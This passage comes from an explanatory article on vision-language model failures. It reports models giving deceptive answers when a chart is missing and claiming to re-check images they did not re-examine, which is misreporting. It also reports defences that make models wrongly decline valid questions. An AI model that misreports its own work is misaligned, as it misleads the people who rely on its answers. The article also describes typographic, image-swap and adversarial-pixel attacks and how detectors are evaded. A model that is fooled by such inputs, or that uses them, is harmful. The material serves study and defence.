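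L(ignores images) − L(uses images) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q).

H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer given only the question, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty given both the question and the image. The difference, I(A; V | Q), is the information that the image adds. Suppose a training set contains questions about the colour of bananas, and 95% of the bananas are yellow and 5% are green. The question alone leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty, and the image removes all of it, so the image adds only 0.29 bits per question. If the two colours were equally common, the image would add a full bit.

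When a model can infer the answer from the question alone, training barely penalises it for ignoring the image. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so training does not discourage the model from answering without the right image. The mathematics describes ideal models and explains why mirages are possible, but it does not predict how often real models produce them.

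### OpenAI's test with missing charts

A developer can add such cases to the training data. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes tasks in which the company removed important content from requests, such as the image a question was about, and rewarded the model for admitting it could not complete the task. OpenAI then removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. Its earlier model o3 gave deceptive responses 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 Thinking.

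The improvement did not last. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave these deception rates for two later models:

| Missing-chart questions | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict output rules | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient output rules | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 put strict rules, such as "Only output an integer", ahead of reporting that the image was missing. This can only be part of the reason, since GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.1 under lenient rules. The rise from 9% for GPT-5 to 34% for GPT-5.1 is harder to interpret, because the two documents describe the scoring slightly differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) reported deception on prompts that resembled ordinary use, and its baseline safety evaluations listed no separate result for missing charts.

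Output rules matter a great deal for documents. Software that processes invoices often requires a bare number, and a model can't report that an invoice is missing in a field that accepts only digits. Ahmed and colleagues saw a similar effect in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, whose mirage rate on blank and wrong images rose from 45% to 90% when it was instructed to answer directly.

### What the activations contain

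Even when an image is present, a model may still give the answer it would have given without one. This is much harder to detect from the model's answers, so *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

The researchers first had another model reword each benchmark question in four ways without changing its meaning. Ovis and Qwen then answered every version with and without the image. If the two answers agreed and were worded similarly, the researchers labelled the answer given with the image "mirage-like". If the answer given without the image was that an image was needed, they labelled the other answer "non-mirage-like". They set aside ambiguous cases.

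Sometimes different versions of the same question produced both labels. For instance, the model might confidently answer "Is there evidence of pneumonia?" without the X-ray, but ask for the scan when the question is "Does this scan show pneumonia?" The researchers kept one reply of each kind as a pair. Both replies concern the same image and almost the same question, which makes it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising the topic.

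The table compares a linear probe on the activations with a simple classifier given only the words of the reply. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Benchmark | Ovis2.5-2B: activations / words | Qwen3-VL-32B: activations / words |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 75% / 62% | 72% / 59% |
| MMMU-Pro (exam questions) | 65% / 58% | 58% / 55% |
| MedXpertQA (medical exams) | 68% / 67% | 57% / 45% |
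| All three | 72% / 65% | 61% / 52% |

The activations do better in every row, though in some only by a few points. A different probe, which used the change in activations between the runs with and without the image, reached 97% and 96% on VQA-RAD. But the labels depend on how the model replies without the image, and this probe uses activations from that run, so part of its success may come from how the researchers defined the labels.

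The labels are also only a proxy for ignoring the image. A model may use an X-ray and still reach the conclusion it would have guessed without it. A probe that predicts the label can therefore usefully show that the model would have answered without the image, but not that the model ignored it.

Ben-Levi and colleagues argue that mirages include two different failures. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text without using visual information. In the other, which they call a spurious image, it builds a false visual representation and answers from that. Removing giveaway wording from questions could help with the first but probably not the second.

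Their evidence is indirect. They had GPT-5-mini judge whether a person would need the image to answer each question. On VQA-RAD, 98% of the mirage-like cases involved such questions, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. They also measured how much the question text helps the model find the right answer a*:

PHI = log p(a* | question) − log p(a* | "What is the answer?").

For Ovis, the text made the right answer more likely on MMMU-Pro (average 1.20) and MedXpertQA (0.30), but less likely on VQA-RAD (−0.41). The researchers infer that mirages on VQA-RAD come mostly from spurious images, and that having a single type of failure makes the probe's task easier there. However, when they trained separate probes on questions that do and do not need an image, accuracy stayed at 58–61%. They present the two failures as a hypothesis, which nobody has yet tested by altering the activations.

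### Swapping the picture in mid-reasoning

A swapped image is harder to catch than a missing one because the model still receives a plausible picture. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (ICML, 2026), Shi, Yang and colleagues swapped images while models were reasoning. They used an image generator to make near-copies of 800 pictures from mathematics and exam benchmarks, changing a detail in each so that the question had a different right answer.

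The model first reasoned about one picture of the pair. The researchers then added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to its reasoning, replaced the picture with the other one, and let the model continue. They counted the final answer as correct if it matched the new picture. In a second version, the user asked for the check in a new message. The table shows accuracy for two sizes of Qwen3-VL. "Thinking" models are trained to write out long reasoning, and "Instruct" models usually answer more directly.

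| Qwen3-VL model | No swap | Swap, model's own "check" | Swap, user asks for a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| 8B Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| 235B Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| 235B Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

All 15 models lost accuracy when they "checked" by themselves, and within each family the Thinking models lost more. The Thinking version of ERNIE-4.5-VL had the largest drop, from 79.9% to 19.6%, while its Instruct version fell from 63.3% to 29.0%. Larger models did no better. Accuracy fell steadily as the researchers kept more of the earlier reasoning, so models seem to stick to what they have already written.

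Accuracy was about the same or lower when Shi and colleagues swapped the image at a point where the model had written a similar remark itself, so the artificial sentence did not cause the poor results. The two Thinking models in the table wrote such remarks unprompted in 93% and 97% of answers. The two Instruct models wrote them in 87% and 91%, after a system prompt encouraged them to.

They attribute the failure to attention, the weight that a model gives to each part of its input. In one middle layer of the 235B Thinking model, attention to the image rose by 1.07 on their scale after the model's own remark and by 2.21 after the user's request. The difference between these increases can't fully explain the failure, because attention started lower in the second case. It reached 2.41 after the remark and 2.85 after the request, and in another layer the two levels were almost equal, although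 accuracy differed by 51 points. Better evidence comes from a direct intervention, in which doubling the weight on the image raised the 8B Thinking model's accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%, about 60% of the improvement that a user's request produced.

"Let me check the figure again" is therefore poor evidence that a model has checked anything. Attention to the image rises somewhat, but the model usually keeps the conclusion it had already reached. A person who wants a real check should ask for it in a new message. Even then, a correct answer shows only that the model used the new image, because it could answer correctly without mentioning that the image had changed.

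### Asking outright whether a video was altered

An older benchmark, *MVTamperBench* (Agarwal, Panda and colleagues, 2024), asked 45 models whether each video showed signs of tampering, and named the kinds of tampering to look for. It altered one second in the middle of each of 3,487 videos in five ways: removing it, repeating it, turning it upside down, covering it with a black rectangle, and replacing it with footage from another video. This produced 17,435 altered clips.

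They scored the replies with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A quarter of the models had F1 scores below about 0.07, and another quarter scored above about 0.85. Scores had almost no correlation with model size. Half of the videos were unaltered, so always answering "Yes" would give a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. A score near zero means a model almost never caught an altered clip. The best models of 2024 could therefore recognise crude edits when the prompt specified what to look for. Less specific prompts led to more false alarms.

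### Training and prompting a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues tried to train models to decline unanswerable questions without a specific warning. They paired each training question with its proper image, a black image, a wrong image of the same general kind (such as a different chest X-ray) and an unrelated image. For the last three, they trained the model to say it could not answer.

They applied the method to ten base models, some more than once with different random starting points. The share of mirages on black and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. On MMStar, a benchmark outside the training data, it fell from 38% to 5%. An AI judge did the scoring, and comparison with human labels suggests that it overcounted mirages both before and after training.

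The researchers retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different subsets of the examples to see which ones mattered. The first three columns of numbers show mirage rates, and the last shows how often the model wrongly declined to answer a question about a proper image.

| Training examples | Black image | Similar wrong image | Unrelated image | Wrongly declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
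| Proper images only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Proper and black | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Proper and both kinds of wrong image | 22% | 15% | 2% | 26% |
| All four | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |

The third row is the clearest evidence that a model can learn to admit an image is absent and still miss a less obvious change. After training on black images, the model caught every one of them but still answered 92% of questions about the wrong picture. The second row shows that this high rate came from the training on proper images, and learning to recognise black images barely reduced it. General refusal training did not help much either. When the researchers taught the model to refuse unanswerable questions about proper images, it still produced mirages 77% of the time.

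Prompting also reduced mirages but increased false alarms. Telling the model to decline when the image did not support an answer lowered the mirage rate to 7%, but the model also declined 38% of questions about proper images. When it first had to decide whether the image supported the question, the mirage rate was 0.8%, and it declined 71% of questions about proper images.

An outside detector stopped mirages in this model about as well as training did. SigLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, reduced the mirage rate to 6% but rejected 26% of proper images. The trained model had the same mirage rate and declined 29% of proper images, but it answered 45% of questions about proper images correctly, compared with 38% for the original model with the detector. When Ahmed and colleagues used the Mirage Probes code as a detector, the mirage rate was 13%, about twice that of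 their trained model.

Similar wrong images remained the hardest case for all the models after training. Even these are much larger changes than most tampering. A model has some chance of detecting that the page doesn't match the question if someone replaces the invoice for £4,150 with another supplier's. But if someone only changes the total to £7,150, the page still contains an answer to "How much is due?", and a model trained in this way will probably give it.

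## Misleading labels on objects

In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple and gave a photograph of it to CLIP, an OpenAI network that matches images with text. CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They called this a typographic attack in their article, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. Unlike a swapped picture, the photograph still shows the apple, so it contains evidence that the label is false.

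CLIP can't generate text, but many VLMs use its image encoder, so its tendency to be misled by labels can carry over to them.

### How a label can make CLIP more certain

OpenAI trained CLIP's two encoders together on 400 million images and captions from the web. One encoder turns an image into a vector u, the other turns a text into a vector v, and training pulls the vectors of matching pairs towards the same direction. To classify a photograph, the user writes one text for each candidate, such as "a photo of an apple". CLIP then computes the cosine similarity between the image and each text:

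s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

A function called softmax turns these similarities into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(100 sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(100 sⱼ).

The factor of 100 is typical of the models that OpenAI released. It means that a small difference in similarity becomes a large difference in probability. Here is an invented example with three candidates:

| Candidate | Plain apple: similarity | Plain apple: probability | Labelled apple: similarity | Labelled apple: probability |
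|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.270 | 81.7% | 0.240 | 0.7% |
| Pear | 0.255 | 18.2% | 0.230 | 0.2% |
| iPod | 0.200 | 0.1% | 0.290 | 99.1% |

CLIP gives some probability to "pear" for the plain apple, so the entropy is 0.69 bits, compared with 0.08 bits for the labelled apple. A threshold of 0.5 bits would therefore flag CLIP's correct answer for the plain apple but not its wrong answer for the labelled one.

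A less effective label could trigger the uncertainty alarm. If the label only made "iPod" as probable as "apple", each would get nearly half of the probability, and the entropy would be above 1 bit. The alarm can therefore miss labels that fool the model completely, even though it catches some that almost do.

### Sticky notes on 1,162 photographs

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect on real objects with 1,162 photographs, covering 660 kinds of objects and 206 words or short phrases. Nine people wrote English words on sticky notes, put each note next to an object unrelated to the word, and photographed the two together with their own phones. The researchers then made two edited versions of each photograph, one with the word hidden by a patch in the note's colour and one with the same word in computer type. Because the scene stays the same, any difference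 in accuracy comes from the writing.

Westerhoff and colleagues then asked models to choose between the object and the word. In one example from their preprint, a clock has a note on it that reads "taxi", and the model gives "taxi" a probability of 87.6% and "clock" 12.4%. If similarity scores are multiplied by 100 before being converted to probabilities, a difference in similarity of only 0.02 is enough to produce that result.

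Across 99 CLIP-style networks, the handwritten notes lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and the typed words lowered it by 36. Larger notes lowered accuracy more. Networks with the same architecture scored between 68% and 92% on the handwritten notes, depending on their training data.

The researchers also tested eleven VLMs, all from 2025 or earlier. The table shows the accuracy of some of them.

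| Model | Word hidden | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Llama3 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% | 87.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

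The smaller LLaVA model scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so it chose the word more often than the object. Both LLaVA models use the same CLIP encoder, which scored only 33.9% alone. The larger model scored 84.9%, which suggests that the encoder's output still contains enough information about the object for a better language model to use. Replacing the encoder may not be a simple remedy. In a preliminary experiment, Westerhoff and colleagues gave a VLM an encoder that had resisted the notes better, and saw no clear gain in robustness.

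The test measures which of two answers a model prefers, and neither lets it report that the clock has a misleading note beside it. GPT-4o's high score shows that it seldom followed the note, but not whether it noticed anything wrong.

### Newer models and more persuasive text

Some later models hardly react to an unrelated word on a sticky note. In *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, scored 99% on both the handwritten and the typed versions. But it scored 55% on SELF, a benchmark for which a model wrote misleading text to fit each picture. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 5% and 17% on SELF.

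Lu and colleagues also tested whether a label misleads through its appearance or its meaning. In 600 attacked images, they changed only the area with the added text. Two open models averaged 57% accuracy on the attacked images. When the researchers blurred, tilted, shrank or faded the words, or changed the font, accuracy rose to 65%. When they removed the words or replaced them with something meaningless or neutral, it rose to 87%, close to the 89% on the original images. In a second experiment, words unrelated to the question had little influence, whether or not they fitted the picture.

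Google's 2026 models show a similar split between easy and persuasive cases. Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, put misleading text on videos. When asked which object a video showed, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the wrong answer suggested by the text in 2.6% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 1.5%. On WorldSense, a set of harder multiple-choice questions about videos, they gave the suggested wrong answer in 56.7% and 41.0% of cases, compared with about 10% without the text.

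One possible explanation is that models rely more on text when they are less sure of what they see. Without any misleading text, Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 97% of the object questions correctly and 69% of the WorldSense questions. But the two benchmarks also differ in format, so this comparison can't confirm the explanation.

It is harder to tell whether an image is a photograph or AI-generated than whether it shows a clock. In *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) added text at the top of images and asked models whether each image was real or AI-generated. The table shows how often the text turned a correct answer into a wrong one on the Ivy-Fake benchmark. One kind of added text was a made-up file path that included the word "real" or "fake".

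| Added text | GPT-5.4: real to "fake" | GPT-5.4: fake to "real" | Claude Sonnet 5: real to "fake" | Claude Sonnet 5: fake to "real" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random words | 7% | 4% | 9% | 7% |
| "REAL" or "FAKE" | 33% | 45% | 61% | 37% |
| File path | 80% | 17% | 97% | 14% |

These models were poor at spotting generated images to begin with. GPT-5.4 recognised 49% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 recognised 42%, so the "fake to real" columns cover fewer than half of the fakes.

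File paths suggesting that an image was AI-generated had much more effect than paths labeling it authentic. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a model accepts the first kind of path as evidence but dismisses the second as misleading. The suspicion in the model's answer seems to depend on which label the path gives, because neither path was good evidence of where the image came from.

Three of the models could answer either directly or after written reasoning, and reasoning increased the attack's success in 42 of 48 comparisons. The examples suggest that the models used the added text in their arguments. Larger models were also often easier to mislead, whereas larger language models had generally been more robust in the sticky-note test. Adding "FAKE" to real images reversed 57% of correct answers from the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 and 89% from the 27-billion version, although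 the larger version was better at the task without the added text.

True labels also changed answers. Lee and colleagues took 100 images that Ivy-xDetector, a specialised detector, had misjudged and added the correct label to each. This fixed 64% of the errors, although random words fixed 38%. The models appear to give weight to relevant words, whether true or false.

### The attention heads that carry writing

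CLIP's final answer may not show a conflict between a label and an object, so *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of the label inside CLIP's image encoder. The encoder has a vector for each image patch and one extra vector, the class token, which gathers information from the patches layer by layer. CLIP computes the final image vector from the class token.

They first pasted the name of a wrong category onto images of 100 kinds of animals and objects. At every layer, they trained one probe to identify the object from the class token and another to identify the pasted word. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was weak in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network. At the last layer, the word probe was more than 99% accurate in every model they tested.

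Attention heads bring this information to the class token, so the next step was to find out which heads were responsible. Hufe and colleagues added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs that had contained little writing. For each head they calculated

T = Σₓ (attention to text patches in x / attention to all patches in x),

where x runs over the photographs. Suppose that in one photograph a head directs 0.40 of the class token's attention to image patches, of which 0.30 falls on the text. This photograph then adds 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75, to the head's score. A few heads had much higher scores than the rest, and all of them were in the second half of the network.

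A high score doesn't prove that a head causes mistakes, so the researchers went down the ranking and tested the effect of switching off one more head at a time:

1. Set the head's contribution to the class token to zero.
2. If accuracy on labelled images does not improve, leave the head on and try the next one.
3. If accuracy improves, keep the head off, provided that accuracy on ordinary images stays within one percentage point of the original.
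4. Stop when a head would exceed that limit, or after ten heads in a row without improvement.

This procedure switched off 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model and 29 of 288 in the next size up, ViT-L. On separate photographs with handwritten notes, ViT-L's accuracy rose from 54% to 71%. In a related model for diagnosing skin cancer, added text had lowered accuracy on one dataset from 84% to 62%, and the procedure raised it to 81%.

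The models lose accuracy mainly at reading. On ordinary object photographs, accuracy changed by less than one point in most tests and fell by at most 1.7 points. But ViT-L's accuracy at matching pictures of words with the right word from a short list fell from 66% to 36%. Hufe and colleagues therefore recommend these models only where the danger from misleading text outweighs the benefit of reading.

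The researchers also give an example of how the text heads affect the probabilities. For a picture of a firearm with the word "banana" on it, the original model gave "banana" 96.8% and "firearm" 3.2%. When the researchers suppressed the flow of information through these heads, "firearm" rose to 75.4%. The entropy of the two answers rose from 0.20 bits to 0.80 bits, so in this example an uncertainty alarm would again have been more likely to flag the correct answer than the wrong one.

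### A signal for writing, not for deception

One of these heads could be used to detect pasted text. In the smallest model's highest-scoring head, the class token tends to attend to itself when the image contains no text, and more to the image patches when it does. Hufe and colleagues measured the total attention to the patches, which they call the spatial attention norm. It would be 0.40 in the example above. This measure separated images with pasted words from the originals with an AUROC of 0.887.

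Some of the original images also had high values. The researchers found watermarks and copyright notices in them, so the head was responding correctly to text unrelated to an attack.

This makes 0.887 hard to interpret. Because the test counted watermarks as false alarms, it probably understates how well the head detects writing. But it probably overstates how well the head detects deception, since most of the original images contained no writing. An alarm based on this signal would go off almost constantly in a supermarket, where nearly every object has a true label.

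A probe trained for the same task reached an AUROC of 1.0, but it had learned only the superficial look of the pasted text and classified many original images containing real writing as free of text. Detecting a false label requires comparing the meaning of the writing with the object it labels, which neither signal does.

Hufe and colleagues ran ordinary text-recognition software on each image and blurred any writing it found. Blurring gave better results than switching off heads for all five models. On the images with pasted words, it raised the accuracy of one of the larger models from 47% to 80%, compared with 69% for switching off heads. Blurring has the same basic limitation as switching off heads, because it removes true labels along with false ones.

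VLMs need a different procedure because many use the patch vectors as well as the class token. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) find text-related heads by testing random directions in each head's output. For VLMs, they set the whole output of those heads to zero and report substantial gains on questions about images with misleading text.

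### A sticker in a simulated house

A wrong classification can have lasting effects when a robot acts on it. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) tested this in a simulated home, where a robot had to find an object, pick it up and take it to another place. They put a sticker with the object's name, such as "cup", on a surface along the robot's expected route, so that the robot would usually pass the sticker before reaching the real object.

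The robot's original vision software does not respond to written labels, so Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to make the final choice of object. They argue that other current robots have a similar design, and they first confirmed the weakness in a separate navigation system that uses CLIP. Still, the result applies to robots that identify objects this way, not to the unmodified robot.

The experiment started with 1,199 tasks. Without a sticker, the robot completed only 10 of them, and in another 49 it failed only when putting the object down. A wrong pick could clearly be blamed on a sticker only in these 59 tasks. With the sticker present, the robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of the 59, or 68%. It took the sticker itself in 37 cases and, in the other three, a knife that partly hid the sticker.

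CLIP's similarity score did not reveal the attack. The robot accepted an object as its target if the score was at least 0.28. The true target scored 0.28 to 0.30, and other objects scored 0.17 to 0.25. According to Iranmanesh and Liu, a readable sticker scored in the same range as the true target. No threshold could therefore accept the real cup and reject the sticker. In the 19 tasks where the attack failed, the sticker never reached the threshold, which the researchers attribute to viewing angle, obstruction or poor framing.

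Once CLIP had identified the sticker as the target, the robot's software recorded this in a three-dimensional map and did not check it again. Sometimes the robot saw the sticker, explored elsewhere for several seconds and then came back to pick it up.

Iranmanesh and Liu propose three remedies, which they did not test. The robot could require views from several angles before storing a label, use text-recognition software to flag objects with writing on them, or run CLIP again just before grasping. Several views or a second run of CLIP would help if the first view was misleading by chance, but a sticker that is easy to read from every side would probably pass both checks. Flagging text would catch the sticker, but it would also flag ordinary household objects with writing on them, such as cereal boxes and medicine bottles.

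### Warning a model about the writing

A simpler idea is to tell the model that the writing may be false. Lu and colleagues tested artifact-aware prompting, in which the model first inspects the image for suspicious text or logos and then answers the question given its findings. This is close to asking the model whether a label contradicts the object. They compared it with their own method, QuISE, on 8,558 attacked images.

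The table shows accuracy and two measures of the inspection prompt's effects. "Errors corrected" is the share of mistakes caused by the attack that the prompt fixed. "Right answers lost" is the share of answers that were right despite the attack and became wrong with the prompt.

| Model | No defence | Inspection prompt | QuISE | Errors corrected by prompt | Right answers lost with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
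| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2% | 45.2% | 63.4% | 29.2% | 2.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 43.8% | 46.2% | 73.3% | 19.9% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8% | 52.0% | 78.0% | 18.8% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 71.9% | 85.8% | 18.8% | 7.0% |

The prompt helped the most vulnerable model most and slightly harmed the strongest one. It worked fairly well against simple labels. On the photographs with handwritten notes, for example, InternVL3.5's accuracy rose from 79% to 89%, though LLaVA-OneVision's fell from 93% to 87%. But on the tailored text in SELF, where a warning would be most useful, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 55% to 51%. These figures measure final answers, so they don't show how often a model identified the false text during the inspection but followed it anyway.

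Chen and Ghadiyaram tried to counter misleading speech in videos by reminding the model to ignore embedded instructions. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave the attacker's answer 58.8% of the time with the reminder and 60.6% without it. Fine-tuning on videos with misleading speech lowered the rate to 52.0%.

The warning can also be given to the vision encoder, before the language model receives anything. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that takes a written instruction along with the image. Telling the encoder to ignore text made it more robust when a photograph had a sticker in the middle with the wrong category name.

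QuISE replaces text that might mislead the model instead of relying on the model to resist it. It asks the model which pieces of writing could affect its answer, and separate software locates them in the image. It then makes two copies of the image, each with different irrelevant words in those places. If the model gives the same answer to both copies, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the model's answer to the original image. This corrected 68–75% of the errors caused by the attacks and made about 1% or fewer of the right answers wrong. The models could therefore often identify the text that mattered, but they answered much better when it was replaced than when they were warned about it.

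QuISE does not detect whether anyone tampered with the image, so it would treat a false label and a true price tag alike. It relies on the two answers disagreeing when a question requires reading. This safeguard is imperfect, since Qwen2.5-VL with QuISE kept only about 80% of its usual score on ordinary questions about signs and other text.

Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Read or Ignore?* that most tests of typographic attacks encourage this kind of trade-off, because a model can do well on them by ignoring all text. A driving system, for example, has to both recognise pedestrians and read traffic signs. Their benchmark therefore tests both abilities, and they use it to train models to choose when to rely on text.

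## Imperceptible pixel noise and the detectors built against it

In an adversarial perturbation, the attacker changes many pixels by amounts too small for people to notice, so only the model or a detector can flag the tampering. By contrast, anyone who sees a clock with a note reading "taxi" beside it can guess why a model misidentified the clock.

### How tiny changes add up

The bound ε limits how far each pixel value may move, but a 224 × 224 colour image contains 150,528 of these values. As a simplified example, suppose that moving each value as far as the bound allows raises or lowers a model's score for some wrong answer by 0.0001. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically shifts by about 0.04. If the attacker chooses every direction to raise the score, it rises by about 15.

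Neural networks respond very differently to random noise and to an attack of the same size. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) measured this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The network recognised 83% of ordinary photographs and 79% of those with random noise. After an attack, it recognised at most 7% of the photographs it had originally got right.

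VLMs have the same weakness. *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that imperceptible changes to an image can control each token of a VLM's output. A VLM's stated confidence is also made of tokens, so an attacker could in principle control it along with the answer.

Imperceptible noise can also change a model's answer when it is asked whether an image is genuine. In *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) had five models from the Qwen and BLIP families rate how real each image looked on a ten-point scale. Imperceptible changes could move an AI-generated image to the "real" side of the scale, or a real one to the "generated" side. The researchers found these changes using only the models' answers. They asked about the image's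 origin rather than about tampering, but an attacker could probably influence answers about tampering in the same way.

### Two warning signs inside a network

In 2017, some researchers hoped that attacks would leave a measurable trace inside the network. Only a tiny share of possible pixel arrangements look like natural images, and researchers call the region they occupy a manifold. Moving along the manifold changes what a picture shows, for example from a cat to a dog. An attack changes the network's answer while the picture still shows a cat, so Feinman and colleagues assumed it must push the image off the manifold. They used two measurements to look for signs of this shift.

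The first, density, compares an image with the training images in the category that the network chose:

K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²).

φ(x) stands for the activations in the network's last hidden layer, the xᵢ are the training images, and σ sets how close two images must be to count as neighbours. If the network calls an altered cat a dog, but its activations are far from those of real dogs, the density is low.

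The second measurement uses dropout, which switches off a random part of the network. Engineers normally do this only during training. Feinman and colleagues kept it on afterwards, ran each image through the network T = 50 times, and calculated how much each output varied:

U(x) = (1/T) Σ ŷₜ² − ((1/T) Σ ŷₜ)².

Here ŷₜ is the output on run t. For instance, if four runs give "dog" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, U is 0.0025. If they give 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2, U is 0.0925, so the network's answer depends heavily on which parts are switched on.

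A simple classifier that combined the two measurements separated attacked images from the rest with an AUROC of 0.93 on handwritten digits, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on photographs of house numbers. The comparison images included some with random noise, so the classifier was not just detecting noise. The approach looked promising because neither measurement depended on how a particular attack worked. In the same month, *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) also reported that dropout uncertainty could help identify attacked images, but called for much more research.

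The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for five attacks. Its middle columns show how often each measurement moved in the expected direction from the original image to the attacked one.

| Attack | Uncertainty rose | Density fell | AUROC, both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 75% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Many small steps, stopping at the first wrong answer | 83% | 76% | 0.81 |
| Many small steps, continuing well past that point | 4% | 99% | 0.95 |
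| Large changes to selected pixels | 94% | 92% | 0.92 |
| Optimised to change few pixels | 93% | 92% | 0.92 |

The third row suggests that uncertainty alarms can miss attacks. When the attack continued well past the first wrong answer, the network became more uncertain in only 4% of cases, and only the density measure detected the attack. The attack wasn't designed to avoid the uncertainty measure, but it pushed the image deeper into the wrong category, where the network was no longer uncertain.

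### Ten detectors against informed attackers

Feinman and colleagues tested their detector against attacks that were not designed to evade it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows which detector is in use and designs the image to fool both the model and the detector.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers in this way, including the one based on density and dropout, and defeated all ten. Five made the network no harder to attack, three made it only slightly harder, and the last two helped only on simple datasets. Even when the attacker knew nothing about the detectors, six of the ten worked much less well than their designers had believed.

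Testing a detector against an attacker who doesn't account for it can be misleading. Two of the detectors caught at least 98% of altered handwritten digits in such tests, but every attack succeeded once the attacker took them into account, with changes to the images only about 10% larger on average.

According to *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022), the combination of density and dropout uncertainty held up best of the ten detectors. But this only means that it took more effort to attack. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties researchers had thought were intrinsic to adversarial images are not. High uncertainty is a common side effect of some attacks, and an attacker who knows that a detector measures it can avoid it.

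### Why detection is nearly as hard as resistance

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that there is a limit to how much easier it can be to detect an attack than to give the right answer in spite of it.

The theorem concerns detectors, meaning classifiers that can either name a category or reject the image. A detector is robust at distance ε for an image x if it classifies x correctly and, for every altered image within ε of x, either gives the right answer or rejects the image. Tramèr showed that a robust detector can be turned into an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust at distance ε/2.

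Suppose the detector is robust at distance 8. The attacker changes x into x̂, which is at most 4 away. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Give x̂ to the detector. If the detector accepts it, use its answer.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search all images within 4 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and use its answer to that image.

In the first case the answer must be right, because x̂ is within 8 of x. In the second case the search must find an image, because the detector accepts the original image x, which is within 4 of x̂. The search may find a different image x′, but x′ is at most 4 from x̂, and x̂ is at most 4 from x, so x′ is at most 8 from x. Since the detector accepted x′, its answer on x′ must also be right.

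Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε.

Step 2 requires checking all images within some distance, which is intractable for a neural network, so the construction doesn't produce a usable classifier. The theorem also doesn't prove that robust detection is impossible. Slow robust classifiers may be much easier to build than fast ones, in which case a good detector would be less surprising. Tramèr doubts that they are easier, because more data seems to help researchers build robust classifiers, while there is little sign that more computation alone does.

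The theorem is most useful for checking whether a detector's results are believable. A detector's robust accuracy is at least

1 − (error on clean images + false positive rate + share of attacks missed).

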